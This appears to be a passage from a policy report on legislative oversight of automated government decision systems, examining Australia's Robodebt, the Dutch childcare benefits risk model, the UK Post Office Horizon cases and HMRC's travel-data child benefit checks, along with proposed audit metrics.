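1. The error rate, from a random sample. Reviewers should work out the correct answer before they see either the recommendation or the official's decision, or they may repeat the mistake they are looking for. The sample has to include cases that no official saw.
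2. The override rate by outcome, with the numbers behind it. The agency should separate changes that helped the person from changes that hurt them, and break the figures down by office and by group of claimants. It should also count cases in which staff altered an answer after seeing the score, as a check on the hidden changes possible in Poland.
3. The time officials spent on each case, as a distribution. An average of eleven minutes over forty files could mean two minutes on each of 36 files and over an hour and a half on each of the other four.
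4. Results on appeal. The agency should report how many people it notified, how many appealed and how many won, including cases it conceded before a hearing.

The first two sets must come from linked samples. A random sample of 400 notices at Poland's override rate would contain only two or three overrides, too few to judge whether officials were right to make them. Reviewers should therefore check 400 accepted recommendations and, separately, all 116 of the week's overrides. At twenty minutes a case, this takes 172 hours, or less than five weeks for one person.

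Suppose the reviewers find that 20 of the 400 accepted recommendations were wrong, and that 87 of the 116 overrides corrected an error while 29 created one. At that rate, officials missed about 994 errors across all 19,884 accepted recommendations. Adding the 87 errors they corrected gives 1,081 wrong recommendations in total. The final decisions contain 1,023 errors, made up of the 994 that officials missed and the 29 they created. The human check therefore reduced errors by about 5%, which the committee can compare with the cost of the check.

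The time officials spend on each file may help explain a result like this. If they spend two minutes when they accept a recommendation and twenty when they override one, they may be missing errors because they don't look for them. If they spend twenty minutes either way, more time is less likely to help, and the committee should ask what information officials have on the screen.

Appeals can reveal a misreading of the law that agency reviewers share with the system, but like complaints, they are a poor guide to the number of errors. Bunnell's *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* describes another Michigan system that wrongly cut off food assistance to more than 19,000 people with outstanding arrest warrants, without adequate notice or a chance to be heard. In Poland, people could not appeal a profile separately, so a report of no successful appeals would have been true regardless of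 the quality of the scores.

For systems like those in Poland and Kentucky, the committee also has to decide what counts as an error before anyone draws a sample. Reviewers can check whether someone's education or a defendant's past convictions are recorded correctly. Legislators have to judge quotas and defaults themselves where these reflect policy choices, because there is no correct answer to check them against. To do so, they need the cut-offs, the reasons for them and notice of every change.

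## Inquiry evidence: Robodebt in Australia

Good figures are of little use to a legislature if the agency that holds them ignores or withholds them. In 2014 officials at Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits, compared debts calculated by a new method with those staff had calculated by hand. Just over 95% of the amounts differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The department began using the new method widely the next year, in a scheme Australians came to call Robodebt.

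A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel documents and testimony, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. Its evidence gives an unusually full account of what officials and ministers knew at each point when Parliament could have intervened.

### How averaging created debts

Under Australian law, the benefit someone receives depends on what they earn in each fortnight. The scheme relied on tax office figures for a whole year's employment income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it turned those figures into debts:

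1. The system took a person's employment income for the year from tax office data.
2. It divided that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they failed to prove it, the department demanded part of the benefit back.

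Leah, a hypothetical worker, earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000. She then lost her job, claimed benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reported no earnings. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. The system averages her A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives earnings of A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit. With those earnings she would have been entitled to only A$150 a fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$5,850 (A$450 for each of 13 fortnights), although she owes nothing.

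The same sum would be right for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it. But many people on benefits have irregular earnings, and the yearly total can't show which fortnights they worked.

Robodebt used a fixed rule with no machine learning, and anyone with Leah's payslips and a calculator could have found the mistake. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) describes the harms of such a simple algorithm as "entirely predictable from the outset". No technical obstacle prevented Parliament from understanding the method, so Robodebt is better evidence about legislative review than about opaque AI systems.

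### From officials' checks to recipients' payslips

The law allowed averaging in limited circumstances. Before Robodebt, officials used it fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's income had been steady. Under the scheme, the department stopped manually reviewing each mismatch between tax and benefit records.

The department also left recipients to find the missing evidence, although it had legal powers to obtain pay records itself. Some had to account for earnings as far back as 2010–11. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the letters did not explain how or why a debt had arisen, and during certain periods gave no phone number. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society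 of New South Wales.

In a pilot with 2,600 recipients in mid-2015, about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than the budget process had assumed. When someone didn't respond, the department could use their averaged income to calculate a debt. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot's results for the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, but a manager stopped it.

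Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, was one of the staff who saw the problem. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She wrote to Campbell in January 2017, and the Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. Unlike the child welfare workers in Allegheny County, who could reject a score that looked wrong, Taylor needed her managers to change the rule.

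### Before Parliament knew: 2014 and 2015

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy and law. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 one of its officials advised strongly against the proposal. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Royal Commission's account, Human Services then removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its brief to the minister but kept the plan.

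That brief, known as the Executive Minute, went to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, who approved further work on 20 February 2015. It still indicated that the plan needed new legislation, but a reader could easily miss that averaging was the reason. The version that went to cabinet's budget committee on 25 March left out averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Ministers approved it as one of 51 budget proposals in the social services portfolio.

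Parliament therefore lost its best chance to examine the method before it was used. Changing the law would have required a bill, and the government had no majority in the Senate. Finn Pratt, then head of the Department of Social Services, told the Royal Commission that the choice of savings proposals depended partly on which were likely to pass the Senate. This gave the government a reason to prefer a plan that didn't need a bill, but it doesn't prove that anyone dropped the legislation to avoid a vote.

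The budget presented to Parliament in May 2015 included a measure to strengthen "the integrity of welfare payments" and showed the savings expected from it. Members had little reason to ask about averaging, which officials had hidden even from cabinet. The following year, before any committee had examined how the department calculated social security debts, Parliament passed a budget savings Act that made them easier to collect. The Act removed the six-year limit on recovering the debts and let the department stop some debtors from leaving the country.

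### The Senate and the Ombudsman in 2017

By January 2017 recipients, charities and the press were making many of the complaints on which McCubbins and Schwartz's "fire alarms" depend. The Royal Commission concluded that it was clear by then that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it. Ministers defended it instead. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

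Parliament also had misleading figures. The department said about 80% of the initial letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, which the department denied. But neither figure measured whether the debts were correct, and Leah's false debt would have counted among the 80%.

The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee opened an inquiry in February 2017. In June it recommended that the department suspend the programme until it had fixed the unfairness in its procedures, but the government kept the programme running. What officials told the senators or kept from them matters most for legislative review, but the Royal Commission revealed little about it because parliamentary privilege limits how other bodies can use evidence given to Parliament.

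The inquiry was able to examine the Ombudsman's investigation closely. The Ombudsman's staff, who were examining whether the scheme was lawful, among other things, met officials from both departments on 16 January 2017. The Social Services officials knew about the 2014 legal advice but did not mention it. Their department then sought new advice from one of the same lawyers, who, under pressure from a colleague, advised that averaging was acceptable as a last resort.

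On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis in writing. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, decided to withhold the 2014 advice. But Human Services had already given the Ombudsman's office the Executive Minute, which referred to legislation, and the office asked about that reference too. On 1 March Social Services sent both pieces of advice and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to address the concerns. It withheld the instructions the lawyers had received in 2014, which would have shown that the plan was essentially the same.

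So the Ombudsman had the crucial document and still reached the wrong conclusion. His April report gave substantial weight to a letter from Pratt, who had not checked whether his department held contrary advice. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Ombudsman found that the scheme was operating lawfully. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report to defend the scheme.

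On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate using fortnightly pay records. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so a senator or another claimant's lawyer was unlikely to find the ruling.

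### How the courts ended averaging

In 2018 the Department of Social Services asked an outside law firm whether income averaging was lawful. The firm sent draft advice in August. The department paid for it, but nobody had it finalised or showed it to the minister.

The Ombudsman returned to the scheme that October, and his draft report had a section on whether the scheme was legal. In March 2019 Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell at Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that his comments might influence a court case. He then removed the section. Later that month, government lawyers advised Leon that Madeleine Masterton, who had brought the case, had good prospects of winning, but Leon did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman.

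The department had recalculated Masterton's debt within days of her application to the Federal Court. The Attorney-General's Department records the Royal Commission's finding that the government's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging, in her case and in a second one that Deanna Amato brought in June 2019. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. Leon's minister, Stuart Robert, learned of this opinion five weeks later.

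On 19 November 2019 Robert announced that the department would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. Eight days later the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared Amato's debt invalid. Averaging had continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling.

### Senators ask for the legal advice

The same Senate committee had begun a second inquiry in mid-2019. The committee asked what legal advice the government had received and when, and requested the Executive Minute. Robert claimed public interest immunity over both, arguing that disclosure would harm the public interest. In September 2020 the Senate backed the committee's call for him to explain these claims, as reported in InDaily's *Senate call for independent review into Centrelink robo-debt* (2020). He had not complied with the Senate's resolutions by mid-October, according to the Australian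 Greens' *Government defies Senate and fails to provide information on legal advice* (2020), a press release from a party with a senator on the committee.

The government argued, among other things, that disclosure could affect a class action by recipients. It continued to refuse disclosure after the parties had settled the case. By August 2021 Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, was arguing that further lawsuits were possible, Government News reported. The new minister, Linda Reynolds, also claimed immunity for cabinet's deliberations, including those that had shaped the scheme, according to ZDNet's *Gordon Legal on robo-debt class action*.

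The committee rejected the claims. InnovationAus reported that the committee wanted answers to 19 questions about the legal advice and a copy of the minute. In InnovationAus' *Govt keeps robodebt advice secret*, the Greens senator Rachel Siewert said the Senate had never accepted lawyers' confidentiality as a reason to withhold information from it. In November 2021 the committee asked the full Senate to compel Reynolds to produce the documents. ZDNet's *Withheld information sees Senate committee push for robo-debt Royal Commission* reported that by May 2022 the committee still did not have them and was calling for a royal commission.

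Ministers refused to give the Senate the Executive Minute, even though the Ombudsman had read it in 2017 and cited it in his public report.

### What the Royal Commission obtained and recommended

The opposition Labor Party promised a royal commission during the 2022 election campaign, won, and set one up that August. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it. The senators had spent about two years asking for one document, a minute, and the answers to 19 questions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 180 notices to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents, and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours.

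The Royal Commission's legal powers only partly explain that difference. The ministers who had refused the Senate were also out of office, and their successors had promised to expose what happened.

The royal commission's report of July 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other official checks had not really hindered it. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts.

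Two of the 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. In recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider legislation for "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate". Wherever agencies automate decisions, it said:

- the people affected should have a clear path to a review
- departmental websites should say that the agency uses automated decision-making and explain in plain language how it works
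- agencies should make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine.

Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with power to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The body would look at technical aspects as well as fairness, bias and ease of use.

The second and third points of Recommendation 17.1 would have helped with Robodebt, because any outside expert who saw the averaging rule could have constructed a case like Leah's. But both recommendations are only that the government "consider" acting, and neither makes clear whether a system's recommendation counts as automated if an official approves it. The Australian Government accepted both at least in principle. In April 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still complaining that nothing had changed (Chaney 2026, *Safeguards are urgently needed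 to prevent a Robodebt repeat*).

Other recommendations address the earlier failures more directly. Budget proposals should state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point. Department heads should have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman, and the tribunal's successor should publish significant decisions. None of the 57 recommendations would strengthen the power of parliamentary committees to obtain documents. The government rejected the closest proposal, which was to end automatic secrecy for cabinet papers.

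### People, money and corruption findings

The number of people affected depends on the definition. The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reported. The government counts more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

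The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million. Running it and winding it up cost A$971 million, leaving a net loss of A$565 million.

The Federal Court has approved two settlements. The first, approved in June 2021, was for A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. It compensated people for lost interest, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission had published its findings, and the government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

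The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement and puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The average share would be A$3,800. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start in mid-2028 on payments to people who chose an individual assessment.

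The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate but opened an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026 it reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

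It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Their key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial, and it considered the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The two inquiries differ over Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking an obvious question about the missing legislation, and it rejected part of his evidence as untrue. The anti-corruption commission attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to departmental shortcomings, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Morrison's (2026) *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* presented this as a rejection of the earlier findings. Clearing someone of corruption does not establish that they did their job properly, but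 the inquiries do disagree about his evidence.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

The lack of legal authority is the best-documented fault. Lawyers identified it in 2014, Carney in 2017 and the Solicitor-General in 2019. A deeming provision had allowed computers to make social security decisions since 2001, but the scheme had no authority to use averaging. A committee that checked only whether a computer had power to decide would have found nothing wrong. Even if Parliament had legalised averaging, Leah would still have received a demand for A$5,850 that she should not have had to pay. A bill would have helped mainly by making ministers explain the method in public.

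Misconduct explains how the legal problem stayed hidden. The evidence is strongest that officials misled the Ombudsman, because emails show what officials knew and two inquiries reached the same conclusion about Wilson. But removing two dishonest officials would not have been enough to expose the problem, because lawyers left advice in draft, managers stopped bad news from reaching their superiors, and successive ministers accepted assurances without asking to see the advice behind them.

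Political pressure accounts for much of that behaviour. The Royal Commission described a powerful drive for savings and a minister who had made his priorities clear, and it found that officials' need to "just get it done" left concerns unexpressed or unheard. The successive drafts from early 2015 fit this finding, because officials kept the savings and removed the wording that put them at risk. The Royal Commission also accepted that tight budget deadlines were common, so although pressure can explain the motive here, it does not show that a similar budget round would usually produce an unlawful scheme.

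Weak committee powers explain the later events better than the earlier ones. The documented refusals of 2020 and 2021 came after averaging had stopped, so a stronger committee could have established responsibility sooner but could not have prevented the debts. If senators had obtained the legal advice in 2017, it might have ended the scheme. The Royal Commission's evidence can't settle whether it would have, because the Commission could make little use of the Senate's proceedings.

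The role of automation is easy to overstate, because officials who applied the same averaging rule by hand got the same wrong answer. The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", and software made it possible to send thousands of notices a week. But averaging had already expanded dramatically under a manual programme that began in July 2015, a year before the online system went live. In 2017 Tudge restored a manual step before any calculation that used averaging, yet the department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years.

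Overall, the evidence best supports the explanation that officials under pressure to find savings concealed an unlawful method, and that automation multiplied the number of people it affected. Access to the legal advice and the calculation rule is therefore more important to a legislature than an assurance that a human is involved.

### The limits of an inquiry

Even with its powers, the Royal Commission often had to infer what people knew. Many witnesses could not remember key events and direct evidence was scarce, so the Royal Commission relied heavily on emails, briefs and other documents. Leon and Robert gave conflicting accounts of a meeting in November 2019. She said he had rejected an apology and wanted to "double down". The Royal Commission decided that he probably used those words but meant that the government would find other ways to recover debts. An inquiry into an agency that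 keeps fewer records would have much less evidence.

An inquiry into one failure also can't show how often similar schemes go well. Suppose 100 agencies introduce data-matching under the same budget pressure and five produce unlawful debts. A royal commission into one of the five would find pressure, haste and ignored warnings, but it would not know whether the other 95 had them too. The tax office and Services Australia still exchange payroll data through a newer system, which the Royal Commission said had similarities to the old exchange but did not compare with it in detail. A legislature needs routine audits to find out how such systems usually perform, and those audits must include systems that nobody has complained about.

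## Inquiry evidence: Dutch childcare benefits and two British cases

Anyone with Leah's payslips could have found the flaw in Robodebt, but the Dutch officials who investigated childcare benefits worked from the scores of a machine-learning model they could not inspect. The Dutch case is therefore better evidence about AI, although much of the damage came from a harsh rule on recovering money, which would have worked the same way in a paper-based system.

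### The Dutch risk model

Dutch parents pay a daycare provider and claim much of the cost back from the tax authorities. In 2013 the authorities began using a "risk classification model" to pick out applications that were likely to be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked from a data protection investigation and documents that came out after the scandal broke.

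The model gave each application a risk score. Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families* gives the range as 0 to 1. The model used citizenship as one factor, giving higher scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefit and investigated them. The model was also self-learning, meaning that it adjusted its scoring based on experience without a programmer rewriting it.

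Amnesty argues that this produced a discriminatory loop. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of applications contain a small flaw, whatever the applicant's nationality, and that officials open 100 of every 1,000 files from Dutch citizens but 200 of every 1,000 from foreign nationals. They will find 20 flawed files in the first group and 40 in the second. If the model learns from the number of flaws found, without allowing for the number of files opened, it will rate foreign nationals as twice as risky and send even more of their files for review. It is unclear how strong this effect was in the real model.

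An official had to review each flagged application by hand, but Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) points out that the official received no information about why the score was high. Dana's official could at least check a payroll entry with her employer, whereas a Dutch official had no stated reason to verify and could only look for something wrong in the file.

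### All-or-nothing recovery

Officials who looked for problems often found them, and the consequences of even a small one could be severe. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authorities reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and a mother can prove that she paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €10,000, whereas she would have owed about €417 if the authorities had cut her benefit in proportion to the costs actually paid.

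A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result, and the authorities demanded the money at once, in a lump sum. They had to show that fraud detection recovered enough to pay for itself, which gave them a reason to demand as much as possible. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. Eychenne reports that in 2014 Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband sent in proof of their childcare payments. The tax office asked for more papers without specifying which, stopped the benefit, and then demanded €7,000, €9,000 and €5,000 for different years. The journalist Heikkilä interviewed another mother, who received a bill of more than €100,000 and spent nine years dealing with the consequences.

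Amnesty does not attribute all of this to the model. The authorities also investigated whole groups of parents, without using risk scores, because the parents used the same childcare agency. The recovery rule affected those families just as severely. Without the model, the authorities would have picked different families but probably treated them the same way.

### What the Dutch parliament learned, and when

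In 2014 the authorities stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same childcare agency. The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 that the authorities had treated these parents unfairly and should compensate them. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the benefits office, had reached much the same conclusion in a memo that March. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and parliament did not see it until 2020.

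Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, two members of the House of Representatives, kept raising the matter. Leijten was in opposition, but Omtzigt belonged to a governing party and was pressing ministers from his own coalition. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported much of what the ministers left out of their answers. Amnesty lists inadequate and incorrect information and the obstruction of investigations among the causes of the scandal. It adds that politicians, journalists and oversight bodies could not obtain meaningful information about how the model worked, or even about its existence. Members could therefore question officials' treatment of families for years without being able to ask how a computer had selected those families.

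The Dutch Data Protection Authority filled part of that gap in July 2020. It found that the tax authorities had kept records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens without needing them, and had used nationality as a factor both in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud. It judged these practices unlawful and the use of nationality discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authorities €2.75 million.

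Also in July 2020, the House set up a committee that could question witnesses under oath. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, came out that December and concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned four weeks later.

### The law that parliament had passed

The committee blamed ministers, officials and judges. It also blamed parliament for passing legislation that left too little room for individual circumstances. The benefits law of 2005 had no general hardship clause. It did not spell out the all-or-nothing rule, but the tax authorities interpreted the law as requiring it, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that interpretation for years before reversing its position in October 2019. In 2013, after television reports that gangs were using Bulgarian migrants to claim Dutch benefits, members of parliament also demanded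 tougher action against fraud.

A second parliamentary inquiry looked at fraud policy across the welfare state. Its February 2024 report, *Blind to People and the Law*, found that government, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people and that the same could happen again.

A legislature has an obvious reason to go easy on a system that enforces its own law. It can easily criticise a minister's algorithm, but criticising the recovery rule meant admitting that members had voted for the framework behind it. The House admitted this only after the court had changed the rule. An audit of the risk model alone would have found that it used nationality, but would not have changed the €10,000 demand.

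### Compensation and reform since 2021

The government offered each recognised victim a fixed €30,000, with a separate and much slower procedure for people with larger losses. By 2025 about 69,000 people had applied, and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Amnesty objected at the outset that a flat payment ignored individual circumstances and gave people no redress for the discrimination.

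Parliament has since added a hardship clause to the law and required the recovery of benefits to be proportionate. Since July 2021, ministers have also had to include the officials' notes behind a decision with the papers they submit to parliament. If ministers had followed that practice in 2017, Palmen's advice would have been harder to hide. A plan to pay childcare providers directly, so that parents no longer have to claim and repay large sums, has been delayed until 2029.

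There has been less progress on algorithms. The data protection authority said "very little has changed" and warned that public bodies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

### Horizon and the computer that courts believed

In Britain, Parliament contributed to a scandal by removing a safeguard. The Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Horizon calculated how much money a branch should hold. It was not AI and made no recommendations. If a branch held less than Horizon calculated, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt owed by the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. The Post Office also prosecuted many subpostmasters itself. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), Horizon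 evidence reportedly led to more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. The software turned out to have faults that could show shortfalls when no money was missing.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 restricted the use of computer evidence. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), anyone who relied on a computer's statement had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault could not have affected the contents. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. The Law Gazette reports that the Commission had concluded that the section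 "serves no useful purpose". Parliament repealed it in 1999, in one section of a long Act on youth justice and criminal evidence.

Since then the courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it was not. But as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, someone without access to the system is unlikely to have evidence of a fault. The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled access to Horizon. Seema Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for Horizon data before her trial in 2010 and never got what they needed to test the system properly. A jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

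Section 69 might not have saved her. Prosecutors could often satisfy it with a statement from someone familiar with the computer, and Fujitsu employees were willing to tell courts that Horizon worked. The Post Office also failed to disclose faults it knew about, which breached its duties as a prosecutor regardless of the rule on computer evidence. Section 69 would at least have made the prosecution address whether the computer was working properly in every case, and a witness who wrongly vouched for the system would have done so on a specific legal point. The repeal probably made wrongful convictions easier to obtain, but it was not their only cause.

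### Fifteen years of raising cases

Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. James Arbuthnot, then a Conservative MP with an affected constituent, took up the cause, as did the Labour MP Kevan Jones. Both now sit in the Lords, Jones as Lord Beamish. Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired independent investigators in 2012, then rejected their criticisms and ended their work. MPs debated the matter in December 2014. In February 2015, the Commons business committee questioned Post Office executives, who insisted that the system was sound.

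Members kept subpostmasters' complaints in public view, but they had no means of testing Horizon and no power to overturn a conviction. The civil courts could order disclosure, and after more than 500 subpostmasters sued, the High Court ruled in December 2019 that faults in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. Most of the others still stood in January 2024, when a television drama caused public outrage. Within days the prime minister promised legislation to quash them, and the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law on 24 May.

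The Act quashed all convictions that met conditions on the date, the type of offence, the prosecutor and the use of Horizon in the branch, and did not require individual appeals. It was remarkable for Parliament to overturn court verdicts, and ministers accepted that doing so might clear some guilty people. They judged this better than leaving hundreds of innocent people, many of whom no longer trusted the courts, to appeal one by one.

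The Act was written around Horizon, so it does not cover convictions involving Capture, the faulty program that some branches used earlier. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish said there were fewer than 30 Capture cases and complained that the Post Office was opposing the first to reach the Court of Appeal. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that these convictions were unsafe.

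### Where reform of the presumption stands

The presumption is still in force. The Ministry of Justice took evidence on it from January to April 2025. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence generated by software, including AI, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as text messages and breathalyser readings. If an English agency prosecuted Dana for hiding income, a reform on those lines would cover evidence from the agency's data-matching software.

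In March 2026 the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption in an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Courts could still have accepted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but otherwise they would have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot told the House that France, Germany and India were all stricter than Britain and that "their criminal processes have not ground to a halt". But he had the impression that the minister preferred to change the criminal procedure rules, which are written by a committee of mostly judges and lawyers. Another supporter, Baroness Kidron, called the change of rules a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant could challenge a system without proper access to it, a question the amendment would also have left largely to future court rules. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment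 after the minister promised to keep working on the issue, as Parallel Parliament records.

According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members worried about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer was working. They approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. The draft rules would promote compliance with existing law on hearsay from computers, a more modest aim than abolishing the presumption. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October and left the part on hearsay unchanged.

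The worry about requiring proof in every case is reasonable, since courts handle large numbers of driving offences on computer evidence. It is a weaker objection to Chakrabarti's wording, which required proof only after a reasonable challenge.

### Flights out, but not back

The Horizon case took fifteen years to reach a legislative remedy. When Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), wrongly stopped thousands of families' child benefit in 2025, it began correcting the mistake within weeks.

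HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the UK. After the first claim, it may have no contact with a family until the child turns 16, so it can keep paying people who have emigrated. HMRC decided to look for these people in Home Office travel records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what followed.

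The Home Office compared claimants' details with information that airlines collect before a flight, and flagged anyone who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. This was simple data matching. The records showed that someone planned to travel, but not whether they boarded. They also missed the return of people who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin and across the land border. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that one family booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023, cancelled it because of serious illness, and received a letter about their supposed absence two years later.

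The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish where anyone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore first checked payroll tax records for signs that the person was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries, immediately stopping payment in each case, and found 61% of the claimants ineligible. A cross-government board that oversees data sharing recommended a wider rollout.

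HMRC then changed the process in three ways:

- It moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available, and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.
- It sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, in place of a six-page one.
- The data now covered absences over five years, up from one. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

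Operational and policy staff agreed on the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC had not named a senior official responsible for the scheme, and it was not required to tell the board or the Home Office about changes to its process. The board had reviewed the system before use, as Green and others recommend, but HMRC then launched a different system.

### How many families, and how quickly HMRC acted

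Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in each case. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told the Commons Treasury Committee in a letter that by late July about 14,400 of these families had proved eligible and 9,300 ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 families (90%) were eligible.

The share of closed cases that ended in a finding of ineligibility rose from 8% in December to 41% in February. Eligible families with documents to hand probably settled their cases first, and in the pilot HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply. The letter does not break down the 9,300 into those who had emigrated and those who had not answered. A committee would have been misled if it had taken either month's figure as a measure of the scheme's accuracy.

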